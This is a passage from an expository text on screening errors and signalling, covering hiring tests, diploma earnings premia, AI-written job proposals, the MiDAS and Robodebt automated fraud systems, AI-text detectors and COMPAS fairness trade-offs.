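Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a larger gain at 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm based on earlier workers' answers and later performance rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The median worker in these jobs stayed 99 days. Testing lengthened tenure by just over 25% and raised the share of workers who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

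Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure tenure. The 25% figure accounts for workers who still held their jobs when the data ended. Hoffman and colleagues find a gain of about 14% when they count only workers who had already left, close to the 12% Autor and Scarborough found on the same measure.

Taylor and Russell's tables compare a test with random hiring, whereas these two studies compare it with the screening employers already used, which is more useful to a firm deciding whether to buy a test. But the 15 firms had chosen to buy the test, and Hoffman and colleagues note that firms less open to new technology might gain less from it.

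### Managers who overrule the test

The 15 firms encouraged their managers to consider the colours but let them hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues count an *exception* for every pair in which a manager hired one applicant and left another with a better colour unhired. The exception rate is this count divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over eight greens, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring three yellows over all ten greens would have made 30, so the exception rate is 27%.

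The average rate was 22%. A manager who picked names at random from a pool with the average mix of colours and the average hiring rate would have a rate of about 32%, so managers seem to have followed the test only loosely.

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with tenure about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Managers can have good reasons for making exceptions, since an interview may reveal something that a questionnaire misses, but if that were their only reason, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Testing also helped less where exceptions were common, lengthening tenure by only about 9% at a location with an exception rate one standard deviation above average.

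The comparison is observational, and its main weakness is that Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. These pools accounted for 84% of hires.

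Some of the greens whom managers passed over were hired at the same location in a later month. They stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over in favour of reds stayed 14% longer than those reds. These results are some evidence against the possibility that the greens in some pools were unusually weak and managers were right to pass over them. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers accepted shorter tenure in return for faster work, though they could measure output per hour for only a quarter of workers.

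The waivers that make a posted cutoff hard to believe benefit the screener at first and harm it only once unable candidates start to apply. The exceptions at the 15 firms, by contrast, seem to have produced worse hires immediately. Such firms could gain from a stricter rule even if applicants never learned of it, so the study supports following a test's recommendations but doesn't show that applicants respond when a firm follows them.

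The study by Hoffman and colleagues also does not show that firms should abolish discretion. Some managers may have valuable information, and a firm could cap the number of exceptions or give managers more feedback on how their hires turned out. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' judgement to be more useful in complex jobs, or where managers supervise the people they hire. The managers in their study generally did not supervise their hires.

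### What employers pay for a pass

Some US states require students to pass an exam to receive a high school diploma. Students who barely pass and those who barely fail are nearly the same on average, because a lucky guess can decide who passes. These errors make screening less accurate, but researchers can use them because they make it almost random who gets a diploma near the pass mark. Any jump in earnings at that point therefore measures how much employers pay for the diploma itself.

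The jump in pay at the pass mark could be very large if employers relied on the diploma alone. Suppose able workers produce 2 and unable ones produce 1, as in Spence's example. Suppose also that the exam has an error rate of 10% and the same mix of candidates as the running example. Then 79% of those who pass are able, so employers would pay everyone who passes 1.79. About 5% of those who fail are able, so they would earn 1.05. Someone who passed would therefore earn over 70% more than an equally capable person who failed. If employers could judge workers perfectly by other means, there would be no jump.

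Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, found little evidence of any jump in earnings at the passing score. They used school records linked to earnings in Florida and Texas. In the working-paper version, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out a diploma premium of 8% in each state, and one above 5% or 6% when they combined the two. A smaller premium could still matter to workers, but that limit is below both the raw earnings gap between people with and without diplomas and earlier estimates that adjusted for other differences between them. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect those differences, and the diploma itself seems to add little.

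In *School qualifications*, a short account of the research, Clark (2010) concludes that a US diploma is only a weak signal of productivity. There are at least two possible reasons. Employers may learn enough from interviews, references and work records to make the diploma redundant, much as employers with a good test of their own don't need to rely on schooling in Kurlat and Scheuer's market. Or the diploma may be poor evidence of ability, for example if most people who keep retaking the exam eventually pass. The earnings comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

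The finding is also narrower than the debate about schooling as a signal. It covers only students who had failed the exam at least once and were taking it at the end of their final year. Employers may reward years of schooling, or a degree from a selective university, far more than this diploma. But for these students, a small premium means a small reward, R, for passing, so those who want a diploma only for its effect on pay have little reason to prepare, however accurate the exam is.

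Evidence from other countries is mixed. Mazrekaj and Cabus (2019), in *Does a High School Diploma Matter?*, made the same comparison with the Dutch school-leaving exams, and their initial results also suggested that the diploma had no effect on earnings. In Finland, students just above a grade boundary in the school-leaving exam go on to get a better education and earn more than those just below it. The difference in yearly earnings peaks at age 48, at between 1% and 5%, and better education explains at most 60% of it.

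The timing of the Finnish premium gives reason to doubt that employers' trust in the grade explains the rest of it. That trust should affect pay most for new workers, and less as employers see how they perform. But the gap is widest at age 48, which looks more like the result of a better start to a career. So when a credential also gives access to further education, a jump in earnings at the cutoff can overstate how much employers rely on the credential.

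### Job applications after generative AI

A written application can serve as a signal because tailoring it to a job takes time. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal when language models such as ChatGPT made writing almost effortless. Their data come from coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and an asking price. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

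Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, a substantial advantage given that bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job successfully.

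After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with that tool, those that took more time were less tailored.

This comparison over time cannot show how much worse employers became at finding good workers, partly because AI may also have changed what workers could do and which jobs employers posted. So Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before language models and simulated removing only the signal. In the model, more able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. Employers see the proposal, which is a noisy measure of effort, but not the effort itself.

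Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between tailoring and ability in the earlier market. That is higher than the 0.42 that Sackett and colleagues report for structured interviews, the best of the methods they reviewed. The figures are not directly comparable, because Galdin and Silbert infer ability from workers' bids and effort rather than from job performance. Their estimate depends on the model's assumption that effort comes more easily to more able workers.

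Without the signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had little other information about ability, since workers' public profiles, including their platform ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Workers therefore competed more on price. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost work to less able workers who charged less.

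Average wages fell by 5%, which made up for the weaker hires and left employers as a group better off by less than 1%. Workers' gains from the market fell by 4%, even though they no longer had to spend time on proposals. In the running example, however, the screener bears the loss from poor selection because what it pays does not adjust. A study of only employers' profits on such a platform could miss a large drop in the quality of selection.

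### Cheap signals and inaccurate tests

A signal that becomes cheaper for everyone and a test that becomes less accurate can both leave the screener knowing less, but they are different problems. A cheaper signal can still separate able workers from less able ones if the requirement rises. If schooling in Spence's example cost both groups a tenth as much, a requirement between 10 and 20 units would separate them as well as one between 1 and 2 did before, and able workers would spend as much as they used to.

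Employers cannot keep raising the standard for written applications in this way, because a proposal can only be so well tailored to a job. And if a language model writes equally good proposals for poor and skilled programmers, a good proposal no longer takes a poor programmer more effort, so employers cannot use proposals to tell the two apart.

When a test becomes less accurate, trying is as hard as before, but scores depend more on luck. People who try harder still score better on average, although the relationship is weaker. In proposals written with the platform's tool, the relationship between time and tailoring reversed, which extra noise would not cause. These proposals look more like a signal that no longer requires effort. This evidence is less conclusive for the market as a whole, since the people who chose to use the tool may have differed from other applicants. The simulation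 does not help distinguish the two explanations because it assumes that proposals carry no information.

Employers can reduce noise by averaging several scores or using a more precise test. But when AI makes a good proposal easy for anyone to write, reading proposals more carefully achieves little unless employers can reliably detect AI-written text. They need evidence that is still harder to produce for workers who can't do the job, such as a supervised piece of work.

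Charging for applications would not be enough, because if employers cannot tell able workers from unable ones, any fee that drives away one group also drives away the other. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of an AI cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, describes how the platform already limits workers' monthly bids and offers a larger allowance through a membership plan.

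### Candidates who never apply

Most of these studies measure the quality of the people employers selected, but in theory much of the damage from errors comes from changes in who applies. Hoffman and colleagues have applicant records only from after each firm began testing, so they cannot tell whether the test changed who applied. If it discouraged people who expected to do badly, part of the 25% gain in tenure would come from self-selection rather than managers' choices.

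Their figures are consistent with this. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed about 120 days on average, yellows 108 and reds 90. If a firm had been hiring the three colours in proportion to their numbers among applicants and then switched to hiring only greens, average tenure would have risen by about 9%. Hoffman and colleagues estimate a rise of 14%, even though the firms kept hiring yellows and reds. They suggest that managers may have hired low scorers only when those applicants were impressive in other ways, which would make the gaps in tenure larger among all applicants than among hires. The pool of applicants may also have changed.

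Clark and Martorell's comparison similarly leaves out students who had dropped out because they expected to fail, since it covers only those still taking the exam at the end of their final year. The Ethiopian hiring experiment and Adda and Ottaviani's study of European research grants are more informative on this point because the researchers observed applications.

Data on hires alone can miss a serious loss. In the running example with e = 0.10 and a cost of 0.2R, only the 30 able candidates apply, and the screener earns 0.27. Suppose the cost rises to 0.95R for half of them, perhaps because they have demanding jobs and little time to prepare. Their 90% chance of passing no longer justifies the cost, so they don't apply. Everyone the screener accepts is still able, and a study of their tenure or output would find nothing wrong, but the screener's payoff has fallen by half, to 0.135.

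## Evidence from audits and algorithmic decisions

Suppose 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, and a computer system flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 90 that are fraudulent and 495 that are honest. Only about 15% of flagged claims are fraudulent, yet committing fraud raises a claimant's chance of being flagged by 85 percentage points. If every flag brings a $1,000 penalty, fraud pays only when the claimant gains more than $850 from it.

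A system can therefore deter fraud well even if most of the claims it flags are honest, and deterrence makes its flags less reliable. If half of the cheats give up, the system flags 45 fraudulent claims and about 498 honest ones, and the fraudulent share of flagged claims falls to 8%.

The harm to honest claimants depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. Suppose a caseworker checks each flagged claim, upholds every fraudulent one and clears 19 of every 20 honest ones. The number of honest people penalised falls from 495 to about 25. The deterrent also gets slightly stronger, because people who claim honestly are now almost never penalised. But if the agency penalises everyone who fails to prove their innocence, and half of the honest people flagged miss the letter or have lost their records, about 250 of them are penalised.

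### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide fraud cases without human review from October 2013 to August 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

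The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That figure is the share of reviewed accusations that were wrong, not the share of honest claimants who were accused, although Carr calls it the system's error rate. A system that flagged 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones would also be wrong in 93% of its accusations if 0.4% of claims were fraudulent. So would a system that picked claims at random, and therefore deterred nobody, if 7% were fraudulent.

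The system's known rules suggest that many of its errors were not statistical. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described claimants' allegations that the system sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy in a person's records, and automatically made a finding of fraud if no answer came within ten days. A discrepancy may be reasonable evidence of an overpayment, but the finding was "Intentional Misrepresentation" (State of Michigan, 2023), and failing to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of intent. Matching the records more accurately would not have corrected that rule. Some discrepancies must also have come from ordinary mistakes in the records, which are closer to the random errors of the theory, but the published figures don't separate these from the errors caused by the rule.

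Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, though not enough. The agency acknowledged that the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people while it ran without human backup, according to the magazine Government Technology. The agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played a part, where the error rate was lower but still significant. The comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

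Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some had their wages or tax refunds seized, and others lost their homes or went bankrupt. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and a 2017 settlement made the new practices binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). A later settlement paid $20 million to about 3,000 people. It covered only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, so most of the accused received nothing from it.

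### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows more clearly how a wrong rule differs from a noisy test. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure from their employers. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and looked for any in which this average was higher than the person's reported earnings. It then asked the person to explain the difference, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

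Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses the job, claims support for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging spreads this income over the whole year, so the worker appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on support. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it for half the year would have the same records, however precise the tax data. Unless they can produce payslips, both get the same debt. The pass-rate gap between these two people is zero, so the scheme gives neither of them a reason to report honestly.

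The scheme also made statistical errors more common by lowering the threshold for starting a case. Glenn (2017), Australia's acting Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the welfare department had been finding about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigating the 20,000 that looked most suspicious. Under the new scheme, it planned about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. Glenn pointed out that the extra cases were generally lower-risk, so a greater share of them might turn out not to be debts. The IRS had the same problem when it extended its fraud filters to more tax returns.

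Some errors came from the records themselves. One woman had left her job in November 2010, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. The department later reduced the debt to zero.

Under the old process, a compliance officer would have asked the woman's employer for payroll records, which officers had legal powers to demand. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after every other means had failed. Robodebt left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. In the scheme's pilot, only 40% of people responded to the first letter. The Royal Commission called the pilot's results alarming. At full scale, it concluded, 60% of interventions could be expected to produce debts that were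 probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

The department's own figures looked much better. About 20% of the discrepancies did not lead to a debt once the person had explained them, about the same share as under the old process. Glenn objected to people calling this an error rate. But the figure leaves out wrong debts among people who never replied. Glenn asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, and it had not.

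Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. That conclusion deserves little weight because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry.

A follow-up report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), shows how few errors are found when the accused have to raise them. It found that the share of debts reduced or cancelled after people contacted the department had fallen from about 16% to 8%. But when the department wrote to 114,653 people that they could ask for a review, only 4,857 contacted it and 707 asked for one. The letters went by ordinary post or email, so some people may never have seen them.

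In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. Some of these people had been paid incorrectly, and averaging sometimes worked in a recipient's favour. The government cancelled the debts because averaging could not prove them, so the refunds do not provide an error rate either.

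In the meantime, the scheme automatically added a 10% fee to many debts, sent debt collectors after former recipients and took money from their tax refunds. The Royal Commission knew of several people who died by suicide after being accused of owing money under the scheme. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

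The scheme probably also deterred little misreporting in the years it examined, because it began in 2015 and went back to 2010–11, when people had no reason to expect such a check.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Drafts and a document's editing history can help a student accused of submitting an essay written by a language model, but the finished text contains no proof of who wrote it. The detector's accuracy therefore matters more than it would if a reviewer could easily check who wrote the essay.

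Early detectors of AI-written text were inaccurate. OpenAI released one in January 2023. In the company's tests, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, a gap of only 17 percentage points. At those rates, if a tenth of essays were AI-written, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

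Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, aimed to have its AI detector flag fewer than 1% of human-written documents, and accepted that it would miss some AI-written text as a result. Even that rate was too high for Vanderbilt University, which turned the detector off in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, and calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false accusations.

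If those accusations fell at random, an honest student who submitted 30 papers would have a 26% chance of facing at least one. If they instead depend on writing style, most students will never face one and a few will face several. Repeated flags would then look like stronger evidence against those few students, even though the detector was making the same mistake each time.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors flag text with predictable wording, which is typical of language models and also of people with a limited vocabulary.

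When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%. An honest essay had a 39% chance of passing as written and an 88% chance after a language model had edited it. Using AI therefore made these writers more likely to pass, much like Penn and Patty's reversed cutoffs. The sample was small and the detectors are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current tools, but the mechanism is still a reason to test any detector separately on the groups of people who will face it.

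More recent detectors can be far more accurate. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and on AI-written counterparts. The commercial detectors did much better than the open-source one. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on longer passages, and was the only one to meet a 0.5% cap on false accusations while still catching most AI-written text. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays and catches 95% of AI-written ones, and a tenth of all essays are AI-written, then about 95% of the essays it flags are AI-written.

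That is good enough to change the argument about detectors in general, but less so for a particular classroom. The passages included product reviews, news articles and extracts from novels, but no coursework. Students also mix their own writing with a model's, which makes it unclear what a correct result would be. Some run their text through "humaniser" programs designed to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still performed well against one of these, but students with access to the detector can keep trying others until one works.

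Human review can help if the reviewers know what to look for. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. People who rarely used language models did much worse. A university that sends flagged essays to the lecturer who set the assignment, regardless of that lecturer's experience with language models, may therefore gain very little from the review.

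### Criminal risk scores

COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Courts in parts of the United States consult its scores when making decisions such as setting bail, but a judge can depart from the score.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

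| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored below 5, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, call ProPublica's standard *error rate balance* and Northpointe's *predictive parity*.

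Both sides had their facts right, and no realistic score could have satisfied both. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In both groups, a test flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't.

| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend, flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Won't reoffend, flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
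| Share of those flagged who will reoffend | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much weaker evidence against someone in the group that reoffends less. To make a flag equally strong evidence in both groups while still catching 16 people in this one, the test could flag only four of its 80 members who won't reoffend. The false accusation rate would then be 5% in this group and 20% in the other.

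Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the conflict is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of a group who will reoffend, D the share of those people whom the test flags, and V the share of flagged people who will reoffend, then the false accusation rate is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × D.

If two groups have the same V and D but different p, their false accusation rates must differ, unless V is 100% and there are no false accusations.

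Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Suppose the scores are *calibrated* in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a group must then equal p. Let x be the average score of people who will reoffend and y the average score of people who won't, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Then

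px + (1 − p)y = p, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

If p differs between the groups, this can hold for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score predicts perfectly.

Patty and Penn interpret error rate balance and predictive parity by asking when a person might wish to belong to the other group. Under error rate balance, nobody has a reason to wish this before the decision, because the same behaviour carries the same chances in each group. Predictive parity removes any reason to wish it after the decision, because the same result implies the same thing about a person in either group. Both interpretations assume that people in the two groups care about the outcomes in the same way.

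The better fairness criterion may depend on whether people respond to the rule. In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) model people who decide whether to commit a crime, knowing that a court will judge them on noisy evidence. As in the compliance condition, the deterrent is how much the crime raises their chance of a guilty verdict. Jung and colleagues prove that a court that wants to minimize crime should apply the same standard of evidence to both groups, even if one commits more crime. This equalizes the groups' error rates but gives up predictive parity.

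For example, suppose the bell-curve test has 10 points of noise, with law-abiding people averaging 60 and offenders 50, and that 50% of one group and 70% of another obey the law. A court trying only to maximize correct verdicts would acquit people who scored above 55 in the first group and above about 47 in the second. Obeying the law would then raise the chance of acquittal by 38 percentage points in the first group but only 28 in the second. Setting the cutoff by the group's rate of obedience, which no individual controls, would therefore weaken the deterrent in the second group. A cutoff of 55 for everyone would restore the deterrent.

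The result assumes that the evidence is equally informative about both groups. It also applies better to trials than to COMPAS, since a defendant cannot change a past record by behaving well now. Still, the figures from Broward County allow a rough check of the incentives. Among Black defendants, 55% of those who did not reoffend scored below 5, compared with 28% of those who did, a gap of 27 percentage points. Among white defendants, the gap was 29 points. The groups were treated almost alike by Penn and Patty's proposed measure, which compares the gaps, but not by ProPublica's. Similar gaps also do not reduce the harm to a Black defendant who is wrongly held in jail.

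Groups can fail a test at different rates even when the test makes errors equally often for each group. Patty and Penn, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, discuss Chicago's traffic cameras, which in 2020 ticketed households in mostly Black areas at more than three times the rate of those in mostly white areas. There is little reason to think that the cameras distinguish between drivers by race. The difference may come from speed limits and driving conditions, which vary across the city, in which case more accurate cameras would not remove it.

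### Firms that stay below a threshold

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. This would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging early. But publishing a rule also lets people see where the cutoff is, and there is good evidence that they use this information.

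In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) studied Spanish firms with annual revenue near €6 million, the level above which a special unit of the tax agency monitors firms more closely. They found more firms than expected just below that threshold and fewer than expected just above it. If firms ignored the threshold, their numbers would change smoothly across it.

The excess was greater in industries whose sales leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that closer monitoring works best when there are records to check, so firms with such records have more reason to avoid it. The pattern also suggests that many firms were under-reporting their revenue, not just limiting their growth.

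This is evidence that firms respond to a known threshold, as all the theory about posted cutoffs assumes. It doesn't show how they respond to errors, because revenue determines only which firms get closer scrutiny, not which have broken the rules. It does show a weakness of choosing audit targets by self-reported revenue, because a firm that hides enough revenue to stay below the threshold also avoids the officials most likely to discover what it hid.

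Openness would have carried much less risk of gaming for Robodebt. A recipient who knew about the averaging could not easily have used it to cheat, because the annual income figure came from employers. Secrecy is easier to defend for systems like the IRS's fraud filters, because a thief who knew the criteria could design a return to get past them. Even then, an outside auditor can examine the criteria without publishing them, as TIGTA did. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

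### Errors that nobody observes

Agencies usually investigate only the cases their system flags, so they learn about false accusations but not about the cheats they missed. In the example at the start, a review of the flagged claims would find 90 fraudulent ones and 495 honest ones. If instead 3% of claims were fraudulent and the system caught only 30% of them, it would flag 90 fraudulent claims and 485 honest ones. The review results would be almost identical, but cheating raises the chance of a flag by 85 percentage points in the first case and by 25 in the second.

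Checking a random sample of unflagged claims would show how much fraud the system catches. Out of 1,000 such claims, an agency would expect to find about one fraudulent claim if the system catches 90% of fraud, and about 22 if it catches 30%. But these checks take staff away from more suspicious cases and bother people who have given no cause for suspicion.

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a high criminal risk score, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended on release. Researchers also have to measure crime by arrests or convictions. Jung and colleagues cite evidence that arrest rates for some drug offences are much higher among minorities, even though the offences are more evenly spread. A score could therefore predict arrests equally well for two groups and still overstate the risk of crime in one of them.

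The number of accusations and the amount of money recovered don't measure whether a system improves compliance. Robodebt's managers judged it by the number of reviews they completed and the savings they made, according to the Royal Commission. A scheme that invented debts could do well on those measures, and so could one that caught everyone who misreported. A good system may even appear to get worse as more people report correctly, because there is less to recover.

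*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark that avoided both problems. The tax authority audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 people, and later sent randomly chosen people a letter warning that an audit was likely. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had reported to the authority, but a good deal on self-reported income. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income afterwards.
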